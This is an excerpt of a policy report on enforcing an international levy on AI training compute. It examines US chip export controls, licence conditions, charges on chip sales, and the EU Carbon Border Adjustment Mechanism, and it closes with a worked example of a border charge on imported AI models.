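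A company from tier 1 could apply once for permission to build in tier 2 countries. American companies with this permission had to keep at least half of their total AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in tier 1 countries, with no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 250,000 more there or in other tier 1 countries. It could have placed the remaining 250,000 in tier 2, but would have had to spread them over at least four countries, because the limit for each was 70,000.

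Permission also depended on 19 requirements, covering reports on installed chips, staff vetting, transport security and the disposal of old hardware. The strictest protected model parameters from theft. Companies had to check their customers and tell the authorities when anyone was training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The rules also extended export controls to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not to open-weight models. CSIS thought this would push tier 2 countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

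The framework never came into operation because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners. CSIS had described both complaints in advance. Oracle planned to spend $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have broken the 7% limit. The framework put Poland and the Baltic states, firm supporters of American security policy, in the same tier as Yemen. The new rule of November 2026 formally repealed most of the framework.

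The location rule is relevant to an AI levy because it limits relocation directly. Participating states could, for example, require every developer that sells in their markets to keep 75% of its compute on their territory, which would cap leakage through moved data centres at a quarter of each company's compute. According to industry figures cited by CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters in tier 1 countries, so most companies could have met the limits without moving anything. But a location rule does nothing about a rival whose data centres were outside from the start.

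### The rules, bills and deals in force in late 2026

Current US rules are a patchwork aimed mainly at China. Besides the control on remote access, exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Sellers to those American buyers must instead send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions remarks by President Trump about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though no policy has followed.

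BIS also said it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower rank in the export control system for any country that tolerates evasion of the rule. This is the closest current US policy comes to putting pressure on a compute haven itself rather than on the companies inside it.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud services, including those that American data centres sell to Chinese customers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not acted, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Another pending bill listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a means of confirming their location, which would also be useful to a levy authority.

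Washington has preferred to make deals with the Gulf states. In May 2025, the UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home with American chips. That November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. In effect, the UAE agreed to pay for access to chips through investment rather than tax.

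### Joining the levy as a condition of the licence

The simplest way to use chips to support a levy would be to make compliance with the levy a condition of the export licence. Suppose Birch, the developer outside the participating states in the earlier examples, rents from a data centre in its own country, and the operator wants 50,000 new chips. The exporting state would issue the licence only if the operator agreed to record each large customer's compute use, report it to the levy authority and pay the charge. If the operator stopped paying, it would receive no more chips.

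This would deal with both routes of leakage. Birch would pay wherever its customers were, and Alder, the developer inside, would gain nothing by moving a training run to Birch's country, because the data centre there would owe the same charge. The charge would also apply to a developer that keeps its best model for internal use.

The November rule already provides much of what a levy on compute would need. Operators must know who their customers are and who owns them, and BIS asserts that its conditions still apply to a chip after export. But a levy would also require knowing how much compute each customer used, whereas the current rule depends on whether a customer is Chinese and whether its access exceeds a fixed capacity.

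Delay is a bigger problem than paperwork. A three-month delay costs the Carnegie data centre as much as a levy of about 1%, so a licensing office that took three months to approve each order could do more harm to an honest operator than the levy. According to ChinaTalk, BIS has become much slower at issuing licences in the past few years. The Diffusion Framework's one-time company approval would suit a levy better than approving each order, since an operator could register once, accept the terms and then order freely.

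The legal basis is also doubtful. Congress gave BIS its powers for national security and foreign policy, and lawyers already question whether those powers cover remote access. A condition that collects money for an international agency would stretch those powers further. The United States would probably need a new statute, which it would need anyway to join the levy.

### Collecting the charge when the chip is sold

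A levy could also be charged on the chips. A handful of companies design nearly all of the advanced chips sold outside China, so an authority that collected from them would not have to find every data centre. Moving a training run would not avoid the levy, because it would already have been paid on the chips.

The rate would look different from a rate on compute. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. Rented at $2.40 an hour for 70% of the time over four years, the chip earns about $59,000. A 3% levy on those receipts is $1,770, or 7% of the chip's price. Rents fall as chips age, so 7% is somewhat high. A levy of 0.1%, enough for oversight, would add at most $59 to the price of each chip, which is too little to make a smuggling route worth setting up.

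In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 AI chips in China, in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25% share.

The arrangement faced two legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the licences are issued, prohibits fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, so the company had no legal instruction to pay and no form for doing so. A court ruling was also harder to get because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted to keep selling.

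For the H200, the US government avoided the ban on export taxes by taxing the chips as imports. Under conditions introduced in January 2026, chips bound for China must first go to the United States for independent testing, according to ServerNews. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they enter the United States as imports, and that same month the president imposed a 25% tariff on them. A court might still treat the tariff as an export tax, since the chips enter the country only to be re-exported.

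The August deal raised hardly any money at first. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so a 15% share could have been worth at most about $7.5 million. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, it later blocked H200s at the border too, to protect its own chip industry. The revenue from such a charge therefore depends on whether the buyer's government lets the chips in.

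A levy on chips could avoid some of these problems. The constitutional ban covers goods that leave an American state, so Congress might be free to tax an American company's revenue from chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. It could also tax every advanced chip that American companies sell, at home or abroad, which would look less like a duty on exports. The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because it was based on the cargo's value, which did not reliably reflect the cost of the exporter's use of the harbour. Courts would therefore be more likely to uphold a fixed fee per chip, set to cover the cost of inspecting the places where chips go, than a percentage of the price.

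A charge on the sale of a chip, however it is drafted, depends on the chip's capacity rather than its use, so it is the same for a chip used to train a dangerous model and one that sits idle half the time. If the participating states later raised the rate, the increase would not apply to chips already sold.

### Refusing chips to non-participants

The harshest option is to stop selling chips to countries that stay out of the levy, or to cap their purchases as was done for tier 2. Several treaty proposals would deny chips to non-members for safety reasons.

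Withholding chips would be a disproportionate penalty for not paying a levy that only funds oversight. If all of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centres earned revenue at the rate the Carnegie facility does when new, a 0.1% levy would raise about $34 million a year. Filling them with H100s would take about a million chips, worth roughly $27 billion. Any country that believed the threat would pay the levy. But if the threat were carried out, chip companies would lose the $27 billion in sales and would object to their governments, as Oracle did about its Malaysian plans under the Diffusion Framework. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, already complains that export controls have given Huawei a $50 billion Chinese market.

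CSIS also expected countries in the capped tier to resent the framework and to work together on a mid-level AI industry that depended less on Washington. The framework never came into force, so nobody knows how far they would have gone. It still seems a real risk, and a larger one for a permanent levy than for a security measure, since governments can join another supply chain simply because it is cheaper.

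### How far control of chips would carry a levy

**Chips already installed.** A licence condition takes effect when an operator orders more chips, and a data centre can keep running the ones it already has. In the Carnegie model the owner replaces its chips every four years, so a haven could train without paying the levy for a few years after it began. Its advantage would shrink quickly, because if chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumed, a four-year-old chip has less than a quarter of the computing power of a new one. BIS also claims authority over a chip whenever its use changes, but its main sanction against an operator that ignores that claim is to refuse to license future chips.

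Chinese companies turned to renting chips when they could not buy them, and some have already looked beyond Southeast Asia. In November, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the US rule on remote access stops will delay the growth of Chinese frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, but it doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau, which must carry it out, has been accused of acting slowly against chip diversion.

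A levy would be easier to enforce here than an export ban because operators would have less reason to ignore violations. An operator that turns away a Chinese tenant loses the whole contract, while one that collects a 1% charge keeps the customer and passes on some of the cost.

Nvidia still had the largest share of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, with 34% of 2.008 million chips, although its shipments were down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei had 28%, and four other Chinese makers, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, together had 19%. The figures are from the research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

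These shares are based on the number of chips, and Chinese chips are much weaker. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, made generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still put its total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith in a Hudson Institute publication, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle to China making more is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

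Very little of that output would be left to equip havens elsewhere. For China itself, the number of chips matters more than the share. Huawei's lowest estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to about 210,000 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 12,000 H100s at full speed, and perhaps three times that in practice, so Huawei could equip about six such clusters from one year's production. The largest runs now use well over 10^26 FLOP and would be harder to match. Refusing to sell chips to China would therefore hold its developers back, but it could not make them pay a levy, and it would give Chinese chip makers more customers.

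American law applies to chips made abroad with American technology, so Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung both paused some shipments to Chinese companies after the November rule, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by ChinaTalk. The Netherlands and Japan supply machines that chip factories cannot do without. All four countries could in principle attach their own conditions, but a Taiwanese charge on Nvidia's chips would fall mainly on American buyers, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

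The method therefore works only if the United States joins. If it does, the levy already covers the 72% of recently installed AI compute located there, and US control of chips can extend it to much of the rest, with China as the main gap. If it does not, the United States is the world's largest compute haven and also decides who gets the chips.

Nothing in current US policy suggests that the government will use its power over chip exports for an international levy. When it did charge for chip exports, it kept the revenue. The licence rule for the five countries also exempts American buyers, including the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute and are most able to move training to avoid a levy.

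## The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism

Chip controls can support a levy only if the government of the exporting country agrees. The EU's CBAM charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain goods abroad, and it does not need the agreement of the governments where those goods are made. It is the largest border adjustment of its kind and the closest working model for a charge on the compute embedded in an imported AI service.

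CBAM grew out of the EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS), which since 2005 has required factories and power stations to hold one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep heavy industry from moving abroad, the EU gave steelworks, cement plants and similar factories many of their allowances free. It is withdrawing those free allowances from the industries CBAM covers and phasing in CBAM's charge on imports at the same pace, between 2026 and 2034.

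The charge applies to aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Most of the covered goods are basic materials, and the EU imports about €111 billion of them a year.

### From the foreign factory to the importer

The EU cannot fine a steelworks in India, so *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) makes the importer responsible. Only an "authorised CBAM declarant" may bring in covered goods. Applicants for that status need a clean tax and customs record and enough money to meet the charge. An importer based outside the EU must use a customs representative who takes on the liability. Since October 2025, companies that import less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year have been exempt, though the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. It frees about 90% of importers but keeps 99% of the emissions within the charge.

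The next step is to calculate embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making the goods. Under the ETS, authorities count everything a plant emits, but a foreign plant may sell only a small part of its output to Europe, so the Commission wrote a method for assigning emissions to each tonne of product. The plant's operator measures the emissions of each production process, divides them by output, and adds the emissions from inputs such as pig iron. The figure includes emissions from electricity for cement and fertilisers, but not for steel, aluminium and hydrogen, because EU states can compensate their own producers of those last three goods for the carbon costs in their power bills.

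An accredited verifier then checks the figures. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the verifier must visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that, and can do some of the remaining work remotely. Verifiers may be based outside the EU if they have the right accreditation. An operator can upload its results to a central registry so that it doesn't have to prove them separately to each European customer.

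Foreign plants do not have to provide verified emissions data. If a plant provides none, the importer uses the default value that the Commission has set for that product and country of origin. A default equal to the national average would give plants with above-average emissions a reason not to report, so the Commission adds a mark-up, which it is introducing in stages. If the national average were 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the mark-up were 10%, every plant emitting less than 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel would have a reason to report, ignoring the cost of reporting.

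That cost matters for small exporters. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder 2026), published by the climate campaign group Sandbag, estimates that a Chinese exporter of flat steel may be better off using the default value if it sends less than 550 tonnes a year to the EU. This threshold falls to 350 tonnes by 2034.

During a trial period from October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions but paid nothing. At first only about one in ten reported actual figures. By the third quarter of 2025, 95% of those importing more than 50 tonnes a year did so, according to the European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). This is encouraging evidence that foreign producers will share data, although no money yet depended on the figures and proper verification had not begun.

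### The price and a worked example

Importers pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The price follows the auction price of ETS allowances, so a tonne emitted in Turkey should cost the same as a tonne emitted in Germany. SteelOrbis (2026) reports prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 for the second and €82.32 for the third. From 2027 the Commission will set the price weekly.

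The importer's obligation is:

certificates due = embedded emissions − adjustment for free allowances − deduction for carbon prices paid abroad

Suppose a company imported 1,000 tonnes of steel in the third quarter of 2026, and making each tonne released 2 tonnes of CO2. The embedded emissions are 2,000 tonnes. At €82.32 per tonne of CO2, the bill before deductions is €164,640, or about €165 per tonne of steel.

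The first deduction reflects the free allowances that EU steelworks still receive. If a European plant would get free allowances for 1.3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of the same steel, the importer subtracts 1,300 tonnes and owes 700 certificates, worth €57,624. This deduction shrinks each year and disappears in 2034.

The second deduction is for any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. Suppose the producer paid €16,000 at home, net of refunds and free allowances, and the average certificate price for the year was €80. The importer then needs 200 fewer certificates and owes 500, worth €41,160, a quarter of the original figure.

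An importer that fails to hand over those certificates pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing certificate and must still hand them over. A company that imports above the threshold without authorisation normally pays three to five times that penalty.

### The calendar

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Imports begin to incur the charge |
| 4 January 2027 | The Commission publishes the price for the last quarter of 2026 |
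| 1 February 2027 | Member states start selling certificates on a common platform |
| 31 March 2027 | First quarterly check that importers hold certificates for at least half of their emissions so far that year |
| 30 September 2027 | Importers submit their first declarations and certificates, covering 2026 |
| 1 November 2027 | The Commission cancels unused certificates for 2026 without compensation |
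| 2034 | Free allowances end and the charge applies in full |

Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that importers who buy too many certificates can request a refund by 31 October, at the price they paid. It also notes that importers do not have to hold certificates during 2026. Companies have therefore been accruing charges since January but have not yet paid any.

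### How much industry carbon pricing has moved

Economists have studied carbon leakage with models and with data on what companies did after a carbon price took effect. Branger and Quirion's 2014 meta-analysis of 25 modelling studies found average leakage of about 14% without a border charge and 6% with one. A newer meta-analysis, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), also finds that models generally predict leakage, but the amounts vary widely. Predicted rates are lower when the carbon price covers more of the world's emissions.

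Studies of what happened under the ETS have found less carbon leakage than predicted. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers covered by the ETS with similar ones outside it, using data from 1996 to 2012. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16% with no detectable loss of output, and there was no sign that they had outsourced carbon-intensive production.

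*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) studied the companies that could move most easily because they already had plants in several regions. Using the emissions that multinationals reported for each region between 2007 and 2014, it found no evidence that emissions had shifted from Europe to the rest of the world. Because the study tracks shifts only within each company, it would miss a European steelmaker losing sales to a foreign rival.

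Other work does find leakage. The 2026 meta-analysis concludes that companies have relocated investment because of the ETS and China's pilot schemes, while the evidence on trade in goods is mixed. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* (World Commerce Review) compares changes over time between sectors and between regions. It estimates that the ETS cut EU emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, but that heavily emitting activity grew outside the EU.

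I don't find the studies that found no carbon leakage very reassuring. They cover years when industry received many free allowances, and from 2012 to 2014 an allowance mostly cost less than €10. A steelworks that pays over €80 per tonne of CO2 and gets no free allowances has a far stronger reason to move.

### What 2026 has shown so far

No study seems to have isolated CBAM's effect on trade volumes in 2026. The charge is small this year because importers can still deduct most of it, and the first payments are months away. American tariffs have also been redirecting steel, so even a clear change in European imports would be hard to attribute to CBAM.

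The best early evidence comes from Indian steel exports during the trial period. In a study cited in the Commission's review, Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini combined export records with estimates of each firm's emissions. Firms about as clean as the EU average, or cleaner, kept their export volumes stable and raised prices by 2 to 3%. The dirtiest firms had to accept prices about 9% lower. European buyers had apparently begun to prefer cleaner steel before the charge cost them anything. The study cannot show whether the dirtiest firms cut their emissions or found other customers.

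### Resource shuffling

A foreign producer can reduce its CBAM bill without reducing its emissions by sending its cleanest output to the EU and selling the rest elsewhere, a practice known as resource shuffling.

Suppose a steelmaker has two mills that each make a million tonnes a year. The clean one emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the dirty one emits 2. The company sells half of its steel to the EU. If it sends equal amounts from each mill, the embedded emissions are 1.25 million tonnes, and at €80 a tonne the bill before deductions is €100 million. If it supplies the EU only from the clean mill, the bill falls to €40 million, but the two mills together still emit 2.5 million tonnes.

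China could easily send only its cleanest flat steel to the EU, because its flat steel exports covered by CBAM amount to about 2.5 million tonnes, or 0.8% of its flat steel production. Neder estimates that Chinese goods would owe €1,385 million a year once the charge applies in full, if their emissions matched the national average. If China sent only its cleanest products, the fees would fall to €303 million. Chinese exporters would then gain €147 million overall, since EU prices will rise as European producers lose their free allowances.

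Default values would prevent this, because every plant in a country would face the same figure. But they would also remove a plant's incentive to become cleaner, and that incentive is the main reason for measuring each plant separately. The EU has tried to get both benefits by accepting a plant's own data unless it suspects abuse.

The treatment of scrap creates a similar gap. CBAM counts scrap metal as having no emissions, which makes sense for an old car but also lets a foreign mill melt down fresh offcuts from another factory and avoid the charge for the carbon released in making them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have counted the emissions from making such offcuts.

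### Exports from the EU

CBAM includes no export rebate, so a European steelmaker that sells 1,000 tonnes in Brazil still bears the carbon costs of producing that steel. Once free allowances end, a producer with the emissions in the worked example would pay the full €164,640.

The Commission accepts in its review that losing free allowances increases the risk of leakage for companies that export a lot. It estimates that CBAM sectors will receive about 15 million fewer free allowances in 2026 and 2027 combined, worth roughly €1.4 billion at €95 each. The border charge makes up for this loss on steel sold inside the EU, but not on steel sold abroad.

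According to EY (2025), the Commission has proposed a temporary fund, financed by 25% of member states' certificate revenue, to help at-risk producers invest in cleaner production. In July 2026 Pascal Canfin, who led the European Parliament's work on the fund, said the committee's version included an export scheme for companies whose foreign competitors pay no carbon price. The December deal on CBAM left the matter unsettled, and the German Steel Federation welcomed the deal but called the lack of a solution for exports a major shortcoming, according to SteelOrbis' *German steelmakers welcome CBAM extension but call for swift solution*.

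One reason for the delay is that trade rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting. Paying a steelmaker to invest in a cleaner furnace is easier to defend than paying it for each tonne it ships abroad.

### The deal of 1 December 2026

Because CBAM covers mainly basic materials, it raises costs for European manufacturers that use them. A German maker of steel shelving pays more for EU steel, because its producers are losing free allowances, and more for imported steel, because it now carries the charge. A competitor in Turkey pays neither cost and can sell finished shelves in Germany without a CBAM bill. The charge on steel could therefore push the manufacturing of steel products abroad.

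On 1 December the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 of these downstream products from 1 January 2028. The Commission had proposed 180, the member states lengthened the list in June, and a parliamentary committee asked for 457, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026).

SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* gives the three tests the Commission used to select goods for the extension. Carbon costs must make up at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. On average, the selected goods are almost 80% steel and aluminium. The extension would raise the value of imports covered to €265 billion a year.

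The deal also tightens enforcement:

- **Shuffling.** Importers will have to trace where steel was first melted and poured. If they cannot show that they are not evading the rules, they must use default values.
- **Online sales.** From 1 July 2028, sellers abroad will owe certificates on all covered goods that they sell at a distance to EU customers, however small the parcel. This stops them from splitting a large order to stay under the threshold.
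- **Exemptions.** The EU can suspend the charge on particular goods in serious and unforeseen circumstances, or when prices keep rising. Parliament had resisted the exemption for prices.

The steel association EUROFER says that hundreds of steel-containing products remain outside the mechanism, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER welcomes stronger CBAM rules but warns of insufficient downstream coverage*. The gap that the Commission wanted to close therefore stays open for steel. But EUROFER welcomed the deal's exclusion of factory offcuts of steel from the emissions calculation, because it feared that counting them would disrupt Europe's scrap market.

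The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the text formally. Even if they do, importers will have only partial reason to fear the additional power it creates, since much depends on the detailed rules for tracing steel. Each extension also makes emissions harder to measure, because a machine may contain parts from a dozen plants, while a slab of steel comes from one.

### CBAM under the WTO's rules on goods

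In *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, Moore (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania calls CBAM's legality under World Trade Organization (WTO) law perhaps the most basic unresolved question about border charges. The dispute is mostly about three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods.

**Article II** bars each member from charging import duties above the rates in its own list. It allows an additional charge at the border if that charge matches an internal tax on similar domestic products, which is why countries can collect VAT on imports. The EU can argue that CBAM matches the ETS in the same way. Critics reply that the ETS is a charge on a factory's emissions, which are not part of the steel that crosses the border.

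In 1987 a GATT panel allowed a similar charge, a US tax on imported products made from chemicals that the US also taxed. The ruling helps the EU, but the taxed chemicals were ingredients of the products, whereas carbon dioxide is released during production. The American law also set a penalty rate for importers who supplied no information. The panel let it stand because the authorities could instead estimate the tax from the usual production method, much as the EU does with default values.

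Article III requires a country to treat imported products no worse than similar domestic ones. Two identical steel beams are probably "like" products even if one came from a much dirtier mill. An exporter could complain that its beam is charged €165 a tonne while a European beam from an electric furnace is charged far less. The EU would answer that a dirty European mill pays the same price for each tonne of CO2, and that importers can deduct the value of European free allowances. The EU's defence is weakest on the mark-up on default values, because no European plant has to pay for emissions it may not have produced.

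Article I separately forbids discrimination between foreign countries. CBAM's charge on a given product depends on its origin, because default values and deductions vary by country.

The EU can use the exceptions in Article XX if its measure is found to breach the other articles. The exceptions allow a country to break the usual rules if a measure is necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or if it relates to conserving exhaustible natural resources and the country also restricts its own producers. In either case, the country must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises protectionism.

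In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on an American ban on shrimp caught by methods that killed sea turtles. It accepted that a country could in principle make access to its market depend on how foreigners produce a good, but it faulted the United States for demanding essentially the same programme from every country and for negotiating seriously with only some of them. CBAM looks less open to the first criticism, because it accepts data from individual plants and gives credit for other countries' carbon prices. Special treatment for one partner would be harder to defend, and in July 2025 the EU promised the United States "additional flexibilities" in applying CBAM. An export rebate would also weaken the environmental defence, because it would lower the carbon price on goods sold abroad.

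Russia began a WTO dispute over CBAM in May 2025, but no panel has ruled on the mechanism. A ruling might not settle much, because the losing government can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

### The objections of trading partners

China calls CBAM a "carbon tariff" that breaks WTO rules. Environment ministers from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa criticised border charges as discriminatory in 2021. They also cite the UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more than poorer ones. A single price per tonne does not reflect that difference. South American exporters complain that they lack much of the required data and would have to spend heavily to collect it.

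The Commission's modelling suggests that CBAM will do little economic harm, changing the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01% by 2035. However, the effect on a single smelter or port could still be severe, and the Commission is assessing its own policy.

### Recognised carbon prices and the American proposal

A country that already charges its factories for carbon can keep some of the money that would otherwise go to the EU, because importers can deduct the carbon price paid there from the border charge. The rules for this deduction are now in place and, according to SteelOrbis, recognise carbon pricing in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The foreign scheme must bind producers and apply to goods sold at home as well as exports. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances, refunds and other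 compensation.

Neder says China's deduction will be very small at first because Chinese companies receive most of their allowances free. Beijing could collect more by charging its steelmakers a higher carbon price, but that price would apply to all their steel, and less than 1% of China's flat steel goes to the EU as CBAM goods. The revenue it could recover is therefore a weak reason to raise the price.

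The Commission is more optimistic and says that CBAM has encouraged the spread of carbon pricing. It counts 80 carbon taxes and trading schemes in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28% of the world's emissions. Turkey's trading system and Britain's border charge, which starts in January 2027, are consistent with the Commission's claim. But governments had other reasons to price carbon, and the count alone does not show how much CBAM contributed.

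The United States has no national carbon price, but Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag suggest in *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that it could collect CBAM charges that would otherwise go to the EU. An American steelmaker selling to the EU could choose to pay its own government a fee equal to the CBAM price, and the European importer would deduct that fee from its CBAM bill. The fee would be voluntary to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. The amount at stake is $300 million to $400 million a year, or 2 to 3% of what CBAM might raise, because American steel is relatively clean.

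Patnaik and his co-authors would put the revenue into a fund for cleaner manufacturing, open only to companies that pay the fee. They acknowledge that the EU might treat the fund as a refund and reduce the deduction, and that the whole plan depends on the EU accepting it. They wrote in April, before the EU had settled its rules on deductions.

Those rules now seem to exclude the fee, because it would be optional and apply only to exports. For the fee to qualify, Congress would have to charge steelmakers for what they sell at home as well, which is the domestic carbon price the proposal was designed to avoid.

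## A carbon-style border charge applied to an imported AI model

Participating states could adapt CBAM to AI by charging for the compute used to train models in non-participating states. No government has enacted such a charge, so the example here is invented and uses round numbers.

Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples that is based in the participating states, moves its next training run to a haven. The run uses $1 billion of compute. Alder sells access to the model worldwide for $10 billion over its lifetime, and customers in participating states pay $3 billion of that. The levy is 2% of the cost of compute, so the same run at home would have cost Alder an extra $20 million.

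### What moving would still save

Customers in participating states account for 30% of Alder's sales, so an import charge modelled on CBAM would cover 30% of the training compute. Alder would pay $6 million and keep $14 million of the $20 million it saved by moving.

If L is the levy due at home and s is the participating states' share of sales, the import charge collects sL. The saving that remains is:

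L − sL = (1 − s)L

An export rebate removes the remaining advantage of training abroad. If Alder trains at home, it pays $20 million and gets back the $14 million that relates to sales elsewhere, so its net payment is $6 million wherever it trains.

| Rules in participating states | Alder pays if it trains at home | Alder pays if it trains in a haven | Saving from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy only | $20 million | nothing | $20 million |
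| Levy and import charge | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| Levy, import charge and export rebate | $6 million | $6 million | nothing |

This is a standard result for carbon taxes. Pomerleau (2020), in *Border adjustments in a carbon tax*, explains that companies have no reason to shift production if the import tax and the export rebate both match the domestic rate.

With the rebate, the states collect sL instead of L from a developer that trains at home, or $6 million instead of $20 million. If Alder would have stayed anyway, the states lose $14 million. If it would have left, they would have collected only the $6 million import charge, so the rebate costs them nothing and keeps the training run where their inspectors can visit it. A rebate is therefore worth having only if many developers are close to leaving.

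The import charge may be enough on its own, because moving also costs money. If the $1 billion run takes 100 days, each day of compute costs $10 million. A move that wastes two days costs $20 million, which is more than the $14 million saving, so Alder should stay. A move that wastes only one day pays off unless participating states make up at least half of Alder's sales. Each state that joins raises that share, which increases the charge on outsiders and reduces the saving from moving.

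Participating states could instead demand the full $20 million from anyone who sells to their customers, with no need for a rebate. Alder would probably pay, since $20 million is 0.67% of its $3 billion of sales there. But a developer with the same training costs and only $100 million of sales in those states would owe 20% of those sales and might well leave the market. If two groups of states applied the rule, they would charge the same compute twice.

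The ordinary import charge is small by comparison. Alder's $6 million is 0.2% of its sales in participating states, while the EU extends CBAM only to goods whose carbon costs are at least 5% of their total cost. Few customers would change provider over 0.2%, so leakage through prices should be negligible. The low rate also limits what the authority can spend on collection, since a $600,000 audit would use a tenth of the charge.

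### Which models to charge for

The EU lists the goods that CBAM covers by customs code. Services have no customs codes, so an authority would have to define the charge by the model behind the service, most simply with a threshold for training compute.

The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. That threshold is too low for a levy. At $2.40 an hour for an H100 chip that achieves a third of its peak speed, a run of that size costs about $20 million. The 2% levy would be $400,000 and the import charge on 30% of sales about $120,000, which might not cover the audit. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, and the import charge would be about $1.2 million.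 A threshold at that level would leave only a few companies to deal with, much as CBAM's 50-tonne exemption frees most importers.

### Counting the compute

The charge depends heavily on what counts as training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and other work.

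If Alder's $1 billion covered only the final run, and its ratio of total to final-run spending matched OpenAI's in 2024, its total would be $10 billion. The levy at home would be $200 million, the import charge $60 million and the saving from moving $140 million. The charge would then be 2% of sales in participating states instead of 0.2%. OpenAI's 2024 ratio may not be typical. Epoch AI also examined the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and concluded that three companies were too few to show whether followers spend a larger share on final runs.

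A levy at the data centre applies to all the compute there, including failed runs. If the border charge left out failed runs, Alder could move its experiments to a haven and pay nothing on nine-tenths of its compute. CBAM handles waste sensibly by dividing a plant's emissions by its output, so a spoiled batch raises the emissions per tonne of the steel that leaves the plant.

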